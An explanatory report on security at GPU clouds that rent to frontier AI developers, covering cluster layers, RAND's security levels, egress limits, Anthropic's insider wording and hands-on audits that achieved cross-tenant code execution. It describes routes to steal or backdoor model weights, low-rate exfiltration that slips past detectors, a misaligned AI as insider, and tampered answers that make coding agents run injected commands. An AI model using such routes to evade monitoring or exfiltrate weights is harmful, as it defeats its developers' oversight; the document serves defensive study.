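# Security of Specialised GPU Clouds That Serve Frontier AI Developers

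## What neoclouds are and how AI developers rent from them

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out clusters of GPUs for AI work. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, and a cluster connects hundreds to many thousands of them so they can work on a single job. CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda are among the best-known neoclouds. Their customers include frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These developers put their training data, code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on the rented machines. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A frontier developer that rents therefore relies on the neocloud for part of its security, and how much depends on how the neocloud builds the cluster and which layers of it the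 developer controls.

### Neoclouds, hyperscalers and landlords

In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) say the word "neocloud" was coined just before October 2024, when SemiAnalysis, the chip-industry research firm they write for, published *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, a guide to the business. According to the guide, neoclouds differ from hyperscalers (the large general-purpose cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) mostly in focus. Hyperscalers sell many services to companies that already keep their data with them. They raise money cheaply, but they charge high prices for GPUs because they are used to high margins on everything else. Neoclouds do almost nothing but rent out GPUs, and they pay more for their capital.

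Neoclouds and hyperscalers also differ in their engineering. Jeremy Duke, the founder of a market-research firm, argues in Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) that hyperscalers designed their systems for elasticity, while AI work needs parallelism and concentrated computing power. A web shop can rent ten small slices of computing capacity anywhere in a region and release them at night, whereas a large training run needs thousands of GPUs close together for weeks, and one slow server can hold up the rest. Customers running such jobs want more direct access to the hardware, which is probably one reason neoclouds so often rent out whole servers.

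Neoclouds frequently rent space from a data-centre landlord, or co-location provider, which supplies floor space, electricity and cooling and normally has no login to the computers. Loizeau (2025), in *GPUaaS revenue will quadruple in the next 5 years*, describes long leases between neoclouds and such landlords as increasingly common. Under what Nebius calls its asset-light model, partners also pay for the computing capacity, while Nebius supplies the architecture and the cloud software (Zacks, *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains*, 2026). A customer of such a cluster may therefore be renting from a company that owns neither the building nor the machines.

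Part of the sector grew out of cryptocurrency mining. Miners already had large power connections and sites full of hot, dense hardware, which were scarce when demand for GPUs outran what the hyperscalers could supply. IREN, which used to earn its money mainly by mining Bitcoin, is dismantling its mining equipment in stages to free power and space for AI. According to wallstreetONLINE's *IREN verliert 17 Prozent* (2026), its quarterly output fell to 402 bitcoins from 2,039 a year earlier, and the conversion should be largely complete by the end of 2026. Miners bring land and electricity to the new business, but a company that mines for its own account has no customers to keep apart from one another, so it has to learn or hire that skill as it converts.

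### A cluster from the bottom up

The bottom layer is the building and its power connection. The industry often measures size by electrical power. CoreWeave (2026) reported over 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September 2026, double its level at the start of the year, and contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts in total. Power supply can also delay deliveries. A switch from temporary to permanent supply delayed Nebius's deliveries to Microsoft at a New Jersey site, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. This layer matters for security because whoever runs the building decides who can physically reach the machines.

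Each server in a rack contains ordinary processors, memory, disks and, in a common design, eight GPUs. Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems join 72 GPUs in one rack. The server's operating system starts programs and controls what each can access, but a user with full administrator rights (root) can override nearly all of its rules. A GPU has its own memory, which holds a model's weights while the model trains or answers questions. A driver in the operating system sends work to the GPU, so whoever controls the operating system normally controls the GPU too.

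Each server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer, separate from the main processors, that can start, stop and reinstall the server remotely. Operators with thousands of machines need it to recover hung servers without sending someone to the rack. The BMC connects to a separate management network, and Nanos and colleagues consider it a design fault if any customer can reach that network.

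Many clusters have another computer inside the network card, called a data processing unit (DPU), with its own processor, memory and operating system. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia's reference design all but requires its own BlueField DPU. Providers often use the DPU to enforce tenant isolation, the barriers that keep one customer, or tenant, from seeing or changing another's data, machines or traffic. A tenant with root access to the server cannot reach firewall and routing rules that run on the DPU, provided the server cannot administer its own network card. BlueField's default setting allows the server to administer the card.

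Two networks connect the servers. The frontend network leads to the internet and carries logins, data and customer requests. The backend network connects only the cluster's servers, and GPUs use it to exchange results during training. In many training clusters the backend is InfiniBand, a fast network that uses keys to separate tenants. Partition keys control which devices can communicate, much as virtual networks do on Ethernet, while a management key stops an unauthorised machine from changing the settings of network devices. Tenants usually share both networks at some level, even when each has its own servers.

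Tenants also share storage servers. A training job reads its data from these servers and saves checkpoints to them at intervals, each containing a full copy of the model's weights at that point. Access rules on the servers control which volumes each tenant can open.

The top layer is the control plane, the software that decides what runs where in a cluster and holds the cluster's credentials. AI clusters usually use Kubernetes, an open-source system that places containers on machines, or Slurm, a job scheduler from supercomputing, or Slurm running on Kubernetes. A container is a packaged program that shares the kernel, the core of the host's operating system, with other programs. The provider also has its own control plane, which assigns machines to customers and takes them back. Customers rarely see it.

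### Four ways to rent

Customers can rent at different levels of this stack. With bare metal, the customer rents whole physical servers and usually has root access. With managed Kubernetes or Slurm, the provider runs the scheduler and the customer submits jobs. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines on the same server. At the top level, the customer rents no machine and instead buys inference, sending prompts to a model and paying for the output. Companies that sell inference are called inference providers, and they often rent their GPUs from another company.

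The usual division of control looks like this, though contracts move individual cells and also settle who answers for a failure in each of them:

| Layer | Bare metal | Managed Kubernetes or Slurm | Virtual machine | Sold inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Neocloud or landlord | Neocloud or landlord | Neocloud or landlord | Landlord, neocloud or inference provider |
| BMC and DPU | Neocloud | Neocloud | Neocloud | Whoever operates the servers |
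| Server operating system | Customer | Neocloud, sometimes with root for the customer | Neocloud below the hypervisor, customer inside the virtual machine | Inference provider or its neocloud |
| GPU and driver | Customer | Mostly neocloud | Neocloud assigns the GPU, customer often runs the driver | Inference provider or its neocloud |
| Frontend and backend networks | Neocloud | Neocloud | Neocloud | Whoever operates the servers |
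| Storage | Neocloud runs the shared servers, customer manages its files | Same | Same | Inference provider or its neocloud |
| Control plane | Customer runs its own scheduler, neocloud hands out the machines | Neocloud | Neocloud | Inference provider |
| Model and data | Customer | Customer | Customer | Inference provider runs the model and receives the prompts |

From left to right, the customer manages less and must trust the provider more. The hardware rows at the bottom hardly change, though. Even a bare-metal customer with root on every server does not normally run the BMCs, DPUs or switches.

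In practice, the categories in these columns overlap. Kubernetes can run on bare metal or inside virtual machines, and ClusterMAX 2.0, SemiAnalysis's November 2025 rating of GPU clouds, lists the choice between the two among the main trends. It also reports that a growing number of neoclouds sell inference from the same infrastructure that they rent out by the GPU-hour. Nebius does both, and Zacks reports that its inference platform, Token Factory, was nearing annual revenue of several hundred million dollars in the third quarter of 2026. One provider's network may therefore carry a bank's prompts, a start-up's training job and a university's experiments, each under a different rental model.

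### How fast the sector is growing

The most common figures for the whole sector come from Synergy Research Group. In October 2025, its *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025) put that year's second-quarter revenue above $5 billion and forecast almost $180 billion for 2030. By April 2026, Synergy put fourth-quarter 2025 revenue at $9 billion, up 223% from a year earlier, and full-year revenue above $25 billion, and it forecast close to $400 billion for 2031. At the 58% annual growth rate Synergy gives, that implies roughly $250 billion for 2030, more than a third above its forecast six months earlier.

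These totals seem high, probably because Synergy's "neocloud revenue" covers more than the companies that matter here. Lightwave's *Neocloud revenue growth is accelerating by over 200% per year* (2025), a trade-press summary of the October numbers, lists OpenAI among the major neoclouds. Synergy's April page puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate category but doesn't make clear whether their sales count towards the total. CoreWeave, by far the largest pure neocloud, took in $1.37 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Nebius took in about $146 million, so it is hard to see how GPU rental alone could bring the sector to $5 billion.

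Company results are more reliable. The three rows below cover the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. Nebius's revenue figures come from Nebius (2026) and its contracted revenue from Zacks. IREN's revenue figures come from IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026).

| Company | Revenue | Growth | Contracted future revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $3.66 billion | 168% on a year earlier | $132.5 billion |
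| Nebius | $981 million | 571% on a year earlier | $38.7 billion |
| IREN | $228 million, of which $200 million from AI cloud | 66% on the previous quarter | $20.3 billion |

Nonrecurring income from the asset-light model contributed about $325 million to Nebius's revenue for the quarter, which inflates its growth. Without it, revenue still rose about four and a half times. The backlog figures in the last column are not directly comparable. CoreWeave's includes its remaining obligations under contracts plus other amounts it estimates it will earn from committed customers, all of which depend on it delivering the capacity on time and keeping it available. The Nebius figure covers only remaining obligations.

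With that caveat, the backlogs give a fair idea of how much building lies ahead. CoreWeave's backlog had reached $104 billion by the second quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026), up from just over $55 billion a year earlier (CoreWeave, 2025). At their latest quarterly revenue, CoreWeave would need about nine years to earn what it has under contract, and IREN's AI business would need about twenty-five. But the big contracts with published terms run for five or six years, so these companies will need much larger fleets than they have today to honour them. CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and construction in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue.

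A few companies account for much of this business. Parameter's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Stock Drops as Third Quarter Beat Can't Offset Weak Outlook*, which covers CoreWeave's third-quarter 2025 results, reports a six-year agreement with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion and a $6.5 billion expansion of CoreWeave's business with OpenAI. CoreWeave again listed OpenAI among the customers that expanded in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no amount. Microsoft, itself a hyperscaler, also rents from neoclouds. AktienCheck's *IREN Aktie* puts its five-year contract with IREN at about $9.7 billion, for four data halls in Childress, Texas, one of which is running. A developer that buys computing from Microsoft can therefore be using a neocloud's machines indirectly. Less public information is available about Anthropic. Nanos and colleagues include it among the companies that currently rent from neoclouds,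 but they name neither a provider nor a sum. CoreWeave's marketing claims nine of the ten leading model providers as customers, and nothing in the other evidence contradicts this.

### Why developers rent

A frontier developer with billions to spend could build its own data centres, and several do, but renting is faster. To build, a company needs a site with a grid connection, a finished building, a large allocation of Nvidia's chips and the staff to make them work together, and it may have to wait for each. Neoclouds have been working to obtain these for years, though they face delays too. In late 2025 CoreWeave's main bottleneck was the supply of powered buildings for its equipment, and it had begun to build its own site in Pennsylvania to depend less on outside data-centre developers.

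Nvidia has a strong reason to keep neoclouds supplied with chips, which benefits the developers that rent from them. It supplies most of CoreWeave's GPUs and invested $2 billion in the company in January 2026. In March it announced another $2 billion investment in Nebius, and it has an option on up to $2.1 billion of IREN shares that depends partly on the deployment of its chips. It has also agreed to a $6.3 billion arrangement under which it can buy capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to others. None of these terms guarantees a neocloud early delivery of chips.

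By autumn 2026 the GPU shortage was severe. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called near-term capacity "effectively sold out" in August, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), the next edition of the SemiAnalysis rating, said that "GPU supply has gone to zero". That is not literally true, but price rises support the claim of a severe shortage. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by a further 10% later in the quarter, according to IBTimes AU's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Customers now also finance much of the construction. At Nebius, more than 90% of the contract value signed in the third quarter came with prepayments. These covered more than the full capital cost of the contracted capacity, up from 50–60% the quarter before.

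This scarcity probably also gives large customers more influence over security than small ones. A customer who wants 64 GPUs next week takes the cluster on offer, with whatever isolation it has, while one who pays for a whole data hall in advance can ask for changes. For example, Microsoft requested a network upgrade at IREN's Texas site, and IREN moved its revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 partly because of that request. Nothing in the reports suggests that the upgrade was related to security, but the episode shows that a customer of that size can get a neocloud to change its network even when this delays the neocloud's revenue.

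### What frontier developers ask for

Frontier developers appear to use that leverage. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent bare-metal clusters, insist on zero-trust policies, and generally limit the neocloud to read-only access to its own systems. The developer usually rents the whole cluster and shares its servers with no other tenants.

Each element closes off a different route of attack. With a whole bare-metal cluster, no stranger's container or virtual machine runs on the same server, so an attacker cannot rent space there and try to break into the developer's workload. The developer also installs its own operating system and runs its own scheduler, so it can update both without waiting for the provider. Under a zero-trust policy, every user and machine must prove its identity and its right to what it requests, even when the request comes from inside the network. Read-only access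 for the operator means, roughly, that the neocloud's staff can see that a GPU is overheating or a cable has failed but cannot log in and change the configuration. Someone who steals an operator's password can therefore see the cluster's health but has no easy way to run programs on it.

However, access can hardly be "read-only" at the hardware and firmware layers. In a rented building, the people who replace broken GPUs, update BMC firmware and keep the switches running mostly work for the neocloud or its contractors. Someone with access to a BMC can reinstall its server regardless of the login policy. At these layers, the developer's protection depends on the provider's discipline and any checks the developer can make itself. Bare metal adds a complication, because a customer with root has more direct access to the firmware and the DPU than one inside a virtual machine, and the next customer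 uses the same hardware.

The evidence for the arrangement is one sentence in an article from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, which names no developer and cites no contract. SemiAnalysis is well placed to know, because it interviews both neoclouds and their customers for its ratings and had test access to 25 providers in 2026. The arrangement also fits what a careful customer would want. But the word "generally" allows for exceptions, and the sentence describes the clusters that frontier developers rent for themselves. Quite different rules may apply to a model that a developer licenses to an inference provider, or runs in a few racks obtained at short notice.

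## What attackers could gain and how much security developers aim for

An attacker who gets into a rented cluster can copy the model weights, steal research secrets and data, tamper with training or with a model's output, use the GPUs without paying, or shut the cluster down. These harms require access to different layers and appeal to different attackers, so a provider can be well protected against one and vulnerable to another. Most published work deals with the theft of model weights.

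### Five kinds of harm

A developer can't get stolen weights back. To copy them, an attacker must reach a place where they are readable, such as a training server on which the attacker has root, or a storage server with unencrypted checkpoints. Stolen control-plane credentials often give access to both. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) compares the cost of training a model with the cost of using a stolen copy. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs the model's architecture, which is easier to steal than the weights, and computing power, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). These models are old, but the gap between the two costs is still the reason to steal weights. States probably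 have the most to gain, because they can use a stolen model without fear of a lawsuit. A rival company would risk prosecution, and criminals would need a buyer or a victim to extort. An insider could sell the weights to any of these groups.

Research secrets take up far less space. In RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor one year behind on methods would therefore need almost three times the computing power for the same result, which gives rivals and states good reason to steal those methods. On a cluster, the secrets sit in training code, configuration files and logs, and read access to one storage volume may be enough to take them. Training data is often there too. Customers'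 prompts pass through inference servers and also attract ordinary criminals, because they contain business and personal information. Secrets can also leak outside the cloud. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes, such as careless conversation and recruited employees, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

Tampering requires write access. An attacker could alter training data or a checkpoint in storage, swap a container through the control plane, or change replies on an inference server. An attacker who controls the firmware might be able to do all of this without being detected by the developer's checks of the operating system. A state might secretly sabotage a rival's training run or plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. A disgruntled insider could do the same with less effort. Criminals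 have less use for sabotage, but a model that writes code for thousands of companies would give them an attractive way to break into those companies.

Stealing computing time requires the least access. A stolen customer account or an exposed scheduler is enough, and the thief doesn't need to read another tenant's data. Thieves mostly do this for money, by mining cryptocurrency or reselling inference. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, 1,000 GPUs are worth $144,000 over a weekend. A frontier developer could absorb that loss, but a thief who can start a job on its cluster can usually also read any data that the job's account can read, and may be able to steal it.

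An attacker can shut down a cluster through the BMC network, the switches, the control plane, or the building's power and cooling. Large training runs are especially easy to stall. Checkpoints limit how much work the developer loses, but GPUs are so scarce that the developer may not find another cluster to move to. Ransom gangs would want that leverage, and so might a state in a conflict or an employee with a grudge. The cost of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. An operator who suspects a break-in has to choose between stopping an expensive run and letting a possible intruder stay.

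### RAND's five security levels

The usual security scale, SL1 to SL5, comes from RAND's 2024 report and covers only the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six people from national-security agencies. It sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and collected 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It found real cases of most of these methods, though usually against other kinds of target. The experts then helped to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks.

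| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of what it requires of a rented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Guarded data centres, a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, security updates within 21 days |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | No machines shared with other organisations, critical updates within 7 days |
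| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A separate room, a hardware limit on outgoing data, confidential computing (encryption of data in use) where available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use, eight independent layers of security |

Renting a whole bare-metal cluster, as frontier developers reportedly do, satisfies the SL3 rule against shared machines. Other SL3 rules fit the neocloud business less well. RAND wants the developer or a high-end professional firm to handle physical security, and explicitly not the building's owner. It also wants any supplier whose staff could reach the weights to be as secure as the developer, which would include the neocloud and possibly its landlord. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet SL4 but that "a more boutique service" might. A neocloud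 that builds a data hall for a single customer could perhaps offer that. RAND thought no one could meet SL5 at the time.

The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Each score estimates whether a single operation could carry out one step towards obtaining the weights, usually assuming the target is an average technology company with only basic security. The experts broadly agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about state attackers. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a state made a top priority.

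The scale is useful for finding gaps in a developer's defences. RAND counts eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, and a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against any of them. Developers can't use the scale to estimate how often attacks succeed, because nobody has a count of attempts. Many of RAND's national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

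### From a scale to draft standards

RAND wrote in 2024 that its security levels for model weights were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. By 2026 several groups were trying to turn them into standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five parallel levels for research secrets, with 44 methods of attack. A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as the fourth for weights and the second for secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels for secrets to disrupt daily work more than the equivalent levels for weights, because people also discuss secrets and remember them.

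The most ambitious attempt is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. It covers sabotage and availability as well as theft, and it treats a misaligned AI model as a possible insider. Its design has no network connection to the outside world. The models are held in "weight enclaves", each of which stays within one facility, runs only approved and signed code, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The task force aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

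This would rule out nearly all of the usual neocloud service. The provider could no longer manage the machines from a remote operations centre. Anyone entering the protected area without an escort, including a technician replacing a broken GPU, would need the highest of five levels of vetting and a second person present. Thiergart and colleagues state what they don't know, including whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Their acknowledgements name security chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack, but this doesn't mean those people endorse the draft.

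Governments are also becoming involved. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first author of the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach the top level. In July 2026 the American standards agency NIST (2026) held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft, an SL3 standard from RAND and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That month NIST also published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and security gaps in purpose-built AI infrastructure and proposes basic recommendations.

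### What a limit on outgoing data buys

Both RAND and the SL5 Task Force rely on a limit on outgoing data, often called an egress limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in.

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, total 8 trillion bits. Copying them out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. For SL4, RAND suggests a much lower limit, enforced in hardware, so that all data leaving the protected site in a year totals no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For this model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 12,700 bits a second.

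| Outgoing rate | Full copy (1,000 GB) | At 4 bits per parameter (500 GB) | With a tenfold discount (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| RAND's 5% a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The limit slows the theft, which helps only if someone notices it or the model goes out of date before the copy is complete. Ninety-three days may be enough against a criminal who sets off an alarm, but probably not against a state, since RAND says most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. At 5% a year, the limit protects the full copy even if nobody notices the theft.

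The right-hand columns show how compression affects that margin. Models still work reasonably well at 4 bits per parameter, so a thief can halve the amount of data to copy for this one. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token, and RAND thinks that a quarter of such a model might be enough to be dangerous. It therefore advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies defences that include making the weights harder to compress and limiting both uploads and transfers inside the data centre.

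A limit also fails if it doesn't cover every route out. RAND's example for SL3 gives approved researchers 1 gigabyte of output a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove the 4-bit copy in ten months, and the heavily discounted version in two. This is presumably why the SL4 limit applies to the total across all connections. On a rented cluster, that total has to include the management network. An attacker who controls the neocloud's switches might also raise the limit, though this is harder to do remotely if the limit is built into the cabling.

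These measures don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A terabyte fits on a single drive, and staff routinely replace failed drives. Encrypting the checkpoints with keys that the neocloud never holds would make a stolen drive useless, though the weights still have to be readable somewhere during training.

The hardest problem is legitimate traffic. If a token takes about four bytes as plain text, RAND's 5% limit lets the whole site send about 400 tokens a second, far too few for a popular chatbot. A cluster that serves 100,000 tokens a second sends out 3.2 megabits a second, and an attacker who could replace the answers with weights could steal the full model in a month at that rate. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. They may have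 had different clusters in mind. A training cluster needs to send out little data, at least until the finished model moves elsewhere, and Thiergart and colleagues would move it on encrypted physical media. They admit that this might make training across several sites infeasible. They also say their limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. That assumption seems not to hold for public inference at scale, and they call for other controls in such cases.

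Two lines of research try to make limits on outgoing data workable for inference. The first compresses the answers. Because text compresses much better than weights do, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests tighter limits for more capable models. The most capable model would pass only a few bits to a weaker one, which would write the full reply. The second checks whether the model would have produced each answer, so that an attacker can't hide weights in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds the rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request.

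In tests on four models, the method in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) caught the cruder attacks quickly but missed some that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, at least within 250 responses. Checks like these can make bulk theft very slow, but they do much less to protect small secrets. At three hundredths of a bit per token, the cluster producing 100,000 tokens a second would need more than 80 years to leak the full model, or about eight with the tenfold reduction, but it would leak a 256-bit encryption key in fewer than 10,000 tokens.

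### What developers promise, and for whose computers

Frontier developers set out their security aims in frameworks that tie protection to what a model can do. Each company writes its own, so we can't infer from Anthropic's wording what OpenAI, Google or Meta promise. Anthropic's framework is still a good test case because the company's staff have argued in public about whether it covers other companies' computers.

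Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Its best-documented security commitment is the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which it first applied in May 2025. Anthropic reported that the measures protected weights against non-state attackers and included limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions. Also in May 2025, it changed a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers; previously it had excluded only those working for a state. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so Anthropic promised less than SL3 on this point.

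The footnote matters a great deal for rented machines. Habryka argued on the discussion site LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against "corporate espionage teams", because executives at Google, Amazon or Microsoft could order someone to take weights from the servers in their data centres. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment without exception. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the change to the footnote dealt with the concern. Another Anthropic employee read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies.

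Habryka thought almost nobody outside Anthropic would read it that way. He estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with 50 to 100 if "insider" meant only Anthropic's own staff. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy defined insiders by their access to the systems that process the weights. His interpretation of the definition fits the text better, and the employee admitted not knowing why it was worded that way. Both thought a large cloud company was unlikely to steal the weights at the time.

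The old wording therefore covered computers owned by third parties, but it's much less clear that it covered the people who work on them. A neocloud technician who services a rented cluster has regular access to systems that process weights. Under the Anthropic employee's reading, the technician is a sophisticated insider and so falls outside the promise. Under Habryka's reading, the promise still applies. The plans behind the standard don't resolve this. A non-binding list of controls from October 2024, still on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), includes decoy weights, temporary access rights and audits for cloud misconfiguration, but nothing specific about a provider's staff or the firmware on its servers.

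Anthropic replaced that version of the policy with a complete rewrite in February 2026, and version 3.3 took effect in May. The employee in the thread had promised to push for clearer wording in the next edition. Anthropic's published summaries of the 2026 changes don't mention insiders or cloud staff, and Clinton had declined to discuss specific partnerships, so a neocloud's other customers and the public have little information to rely on.

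## Hands-on audits of GPU clouds

Customers can seldom check how well a neocloud keeps its tenants apart. The most detailed public tests come from ClusterMAX, the rating of GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis has published since March 2025. From April to July 2026, its testers used 32 clusters from 25 providers much as a customer would. At one provider, they rented space as one customer and ran their own programs inside another customer's space (cross-tenant remote code execution). At others, they could see information about other tenants. Nanos and colleagues published these findings on 30 August 2026, before the ratings.

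### How the tests work

The providers supplied the clusters. Full testing needs at least four servers and has three phases: an audit that takes a few minutes, performance benchmarks that take a few hours, and reliability tests that take a few days, in which the testers simulate hardware failures. For the security part of the audit, a program identifies the type of machine or cluster it is running on and compares the installed software with a list of minimum versions, which SemiAnalysis updates daily from vendors' security bulletins.

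Logging in as a customer shows only part of a provider's security. It doesn't show, for example, how the provider manages firmware or exactly how it prepares a server for the next tenant, so the testers also interviewed providers and their customers about these practices.

In earlier rounds, the testers did little more on security than check versions. In 2026 they also tried known attacks, working from public descriptions of vulnerabilities, some more than three years old, with help from commercially available and open AI models. They discovered no new vulnerabilities, so an ordinary criminal could have used the same flaws. The tests are much weaker evidence of how a provider would fare against a state that holds unpublished vulnerabilities, the kind of attacker assumed in RAND's upper levels.

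Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found and how to reproduce and fix it, and gave each one a 90-day deadline. They report that no deadline expired, because every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify it. When a provider ignored them, responded slowly or became confrontational, they also told its investors and its current and prospective customers. This put a lot of pressure on providers, especially since the testers' firm also rates them, and may have discouraged some from disputing a finding.

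ClusterMAX 3.0, the full rating, followed on 23 September 2026. Nanos and colleagues reviewed 77 providers for it, about three times the number that went through the extensive tests. Nineteen earned Bronze or better. Nebius joined CoreWeave in the top tier, Platinum, and Google joined Oracle in Gold. Microsoft's Azure moved to Silver and Crusoe fell to Bronze.

Security is only one of the ten criteria SemiAnalysis lists for these tiers, and a provider can move up on the strength of the others, which include pricing, storage and monitoring. Scott (2026), in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*, attributes Nebius's promotion to a reliability test. The testers deliberately caused a fault in one of its Nvidia racks, and the system restored the affected server in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human help. CoreWeave's press release announcing its third Platinum rating in a row praised the company's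 health checks, its tools for finding slow GPUs and its continuous testing of idle servers, but didn't mention security or tenant isolation.

### One tenant's code inside another

The most serious failure involved a Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants. The provider used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant what looks like its own Kubernetes cluster inside a larger one. The vCluster documentation instructs providers in this position to give each tenant private servers, but this provider let tenants share servers and parts of the control plane.

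The testers first noticed that they could see information about other tenants: the names of their namespaces (the compartments into which Kubernetes divides a cluster), server labels and each machine's physical resources. They could also tell that the provider moved machines between tenants without reinstalling them. None of this gave the testers access to anyone's data, but they learned that other tenants were present and roughly where they were.

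They then found three more faults:

- The software on the cluster was at least two years out of date. It included Nvidia's GPU Operator, which manages GPU drivers and related software across a whole cluster, so attackers had had years to study its published flaws.
- Kubernetes lets containers send traffic to one another unless a network policy forbids it. The usual precaution is a default-deny rule, which blocks all traffic that nobody has explicitly allowed. The provider hadn't enforced one correctly.
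- Each server runs a kubelet, an agent that starts and stops containers on orders from the control plane. The provider had left every kubelet reachable at a public internet address.

Together these faults gave an attacker three possible ways to get another tenant's credentials or run code in its containers. The testers built a working demonstration of one of them in an afternoon. To avoid attacking a real customer, they used their first tenant to run code in a second one that the provider had set up for them. The provider fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following vCluster's recommendations, but only after the testers had contacted it several times over a few months.

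Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake immediately exposes one tenant to another. Private servers would have made most of these faults far less dangerous. The old software would still have had known flaws, but a tenant who exploited them to break out of a container would have reached only a machine they were already renting. At several other providers, the testers used a known flaw in Nvidia's container software to escape from a container, but they were still inside a virtual machine that separated them from other tenants.

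### How a break-in can change a model's answers

Another tenant on the shared Kubernetes cluster was a prominent inference provider. It sold the output of open models directly and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to many such providers. A break-in there would have affected the provider's customers, including people who had never heard of the neocloud.

A customer's prompt normally travels over an encrypted connection, but the inference provider has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The model's answer is also in plain text in the server's memory until the server encrypts it and sends it back. An attacker who controls the server can therefore read the prompt and change the answer. The customer's software will still report a secure connection, because the altered answer comes from the right server. Checking the model weights wouldn't reveal the attack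 either, because the attacker doesn't need to change them.

A coding agent, a program that lets a model run commands on a developer's computer, may act on a strange answer that a person might ignore. Many users let these agents work without asking for approval at each step. An attacker could insert an extra command or a harmful installation script into the answer, and the agent would run it on the developer's machine or in the company's automated build system, even if the customer's security were otherwise excellent.

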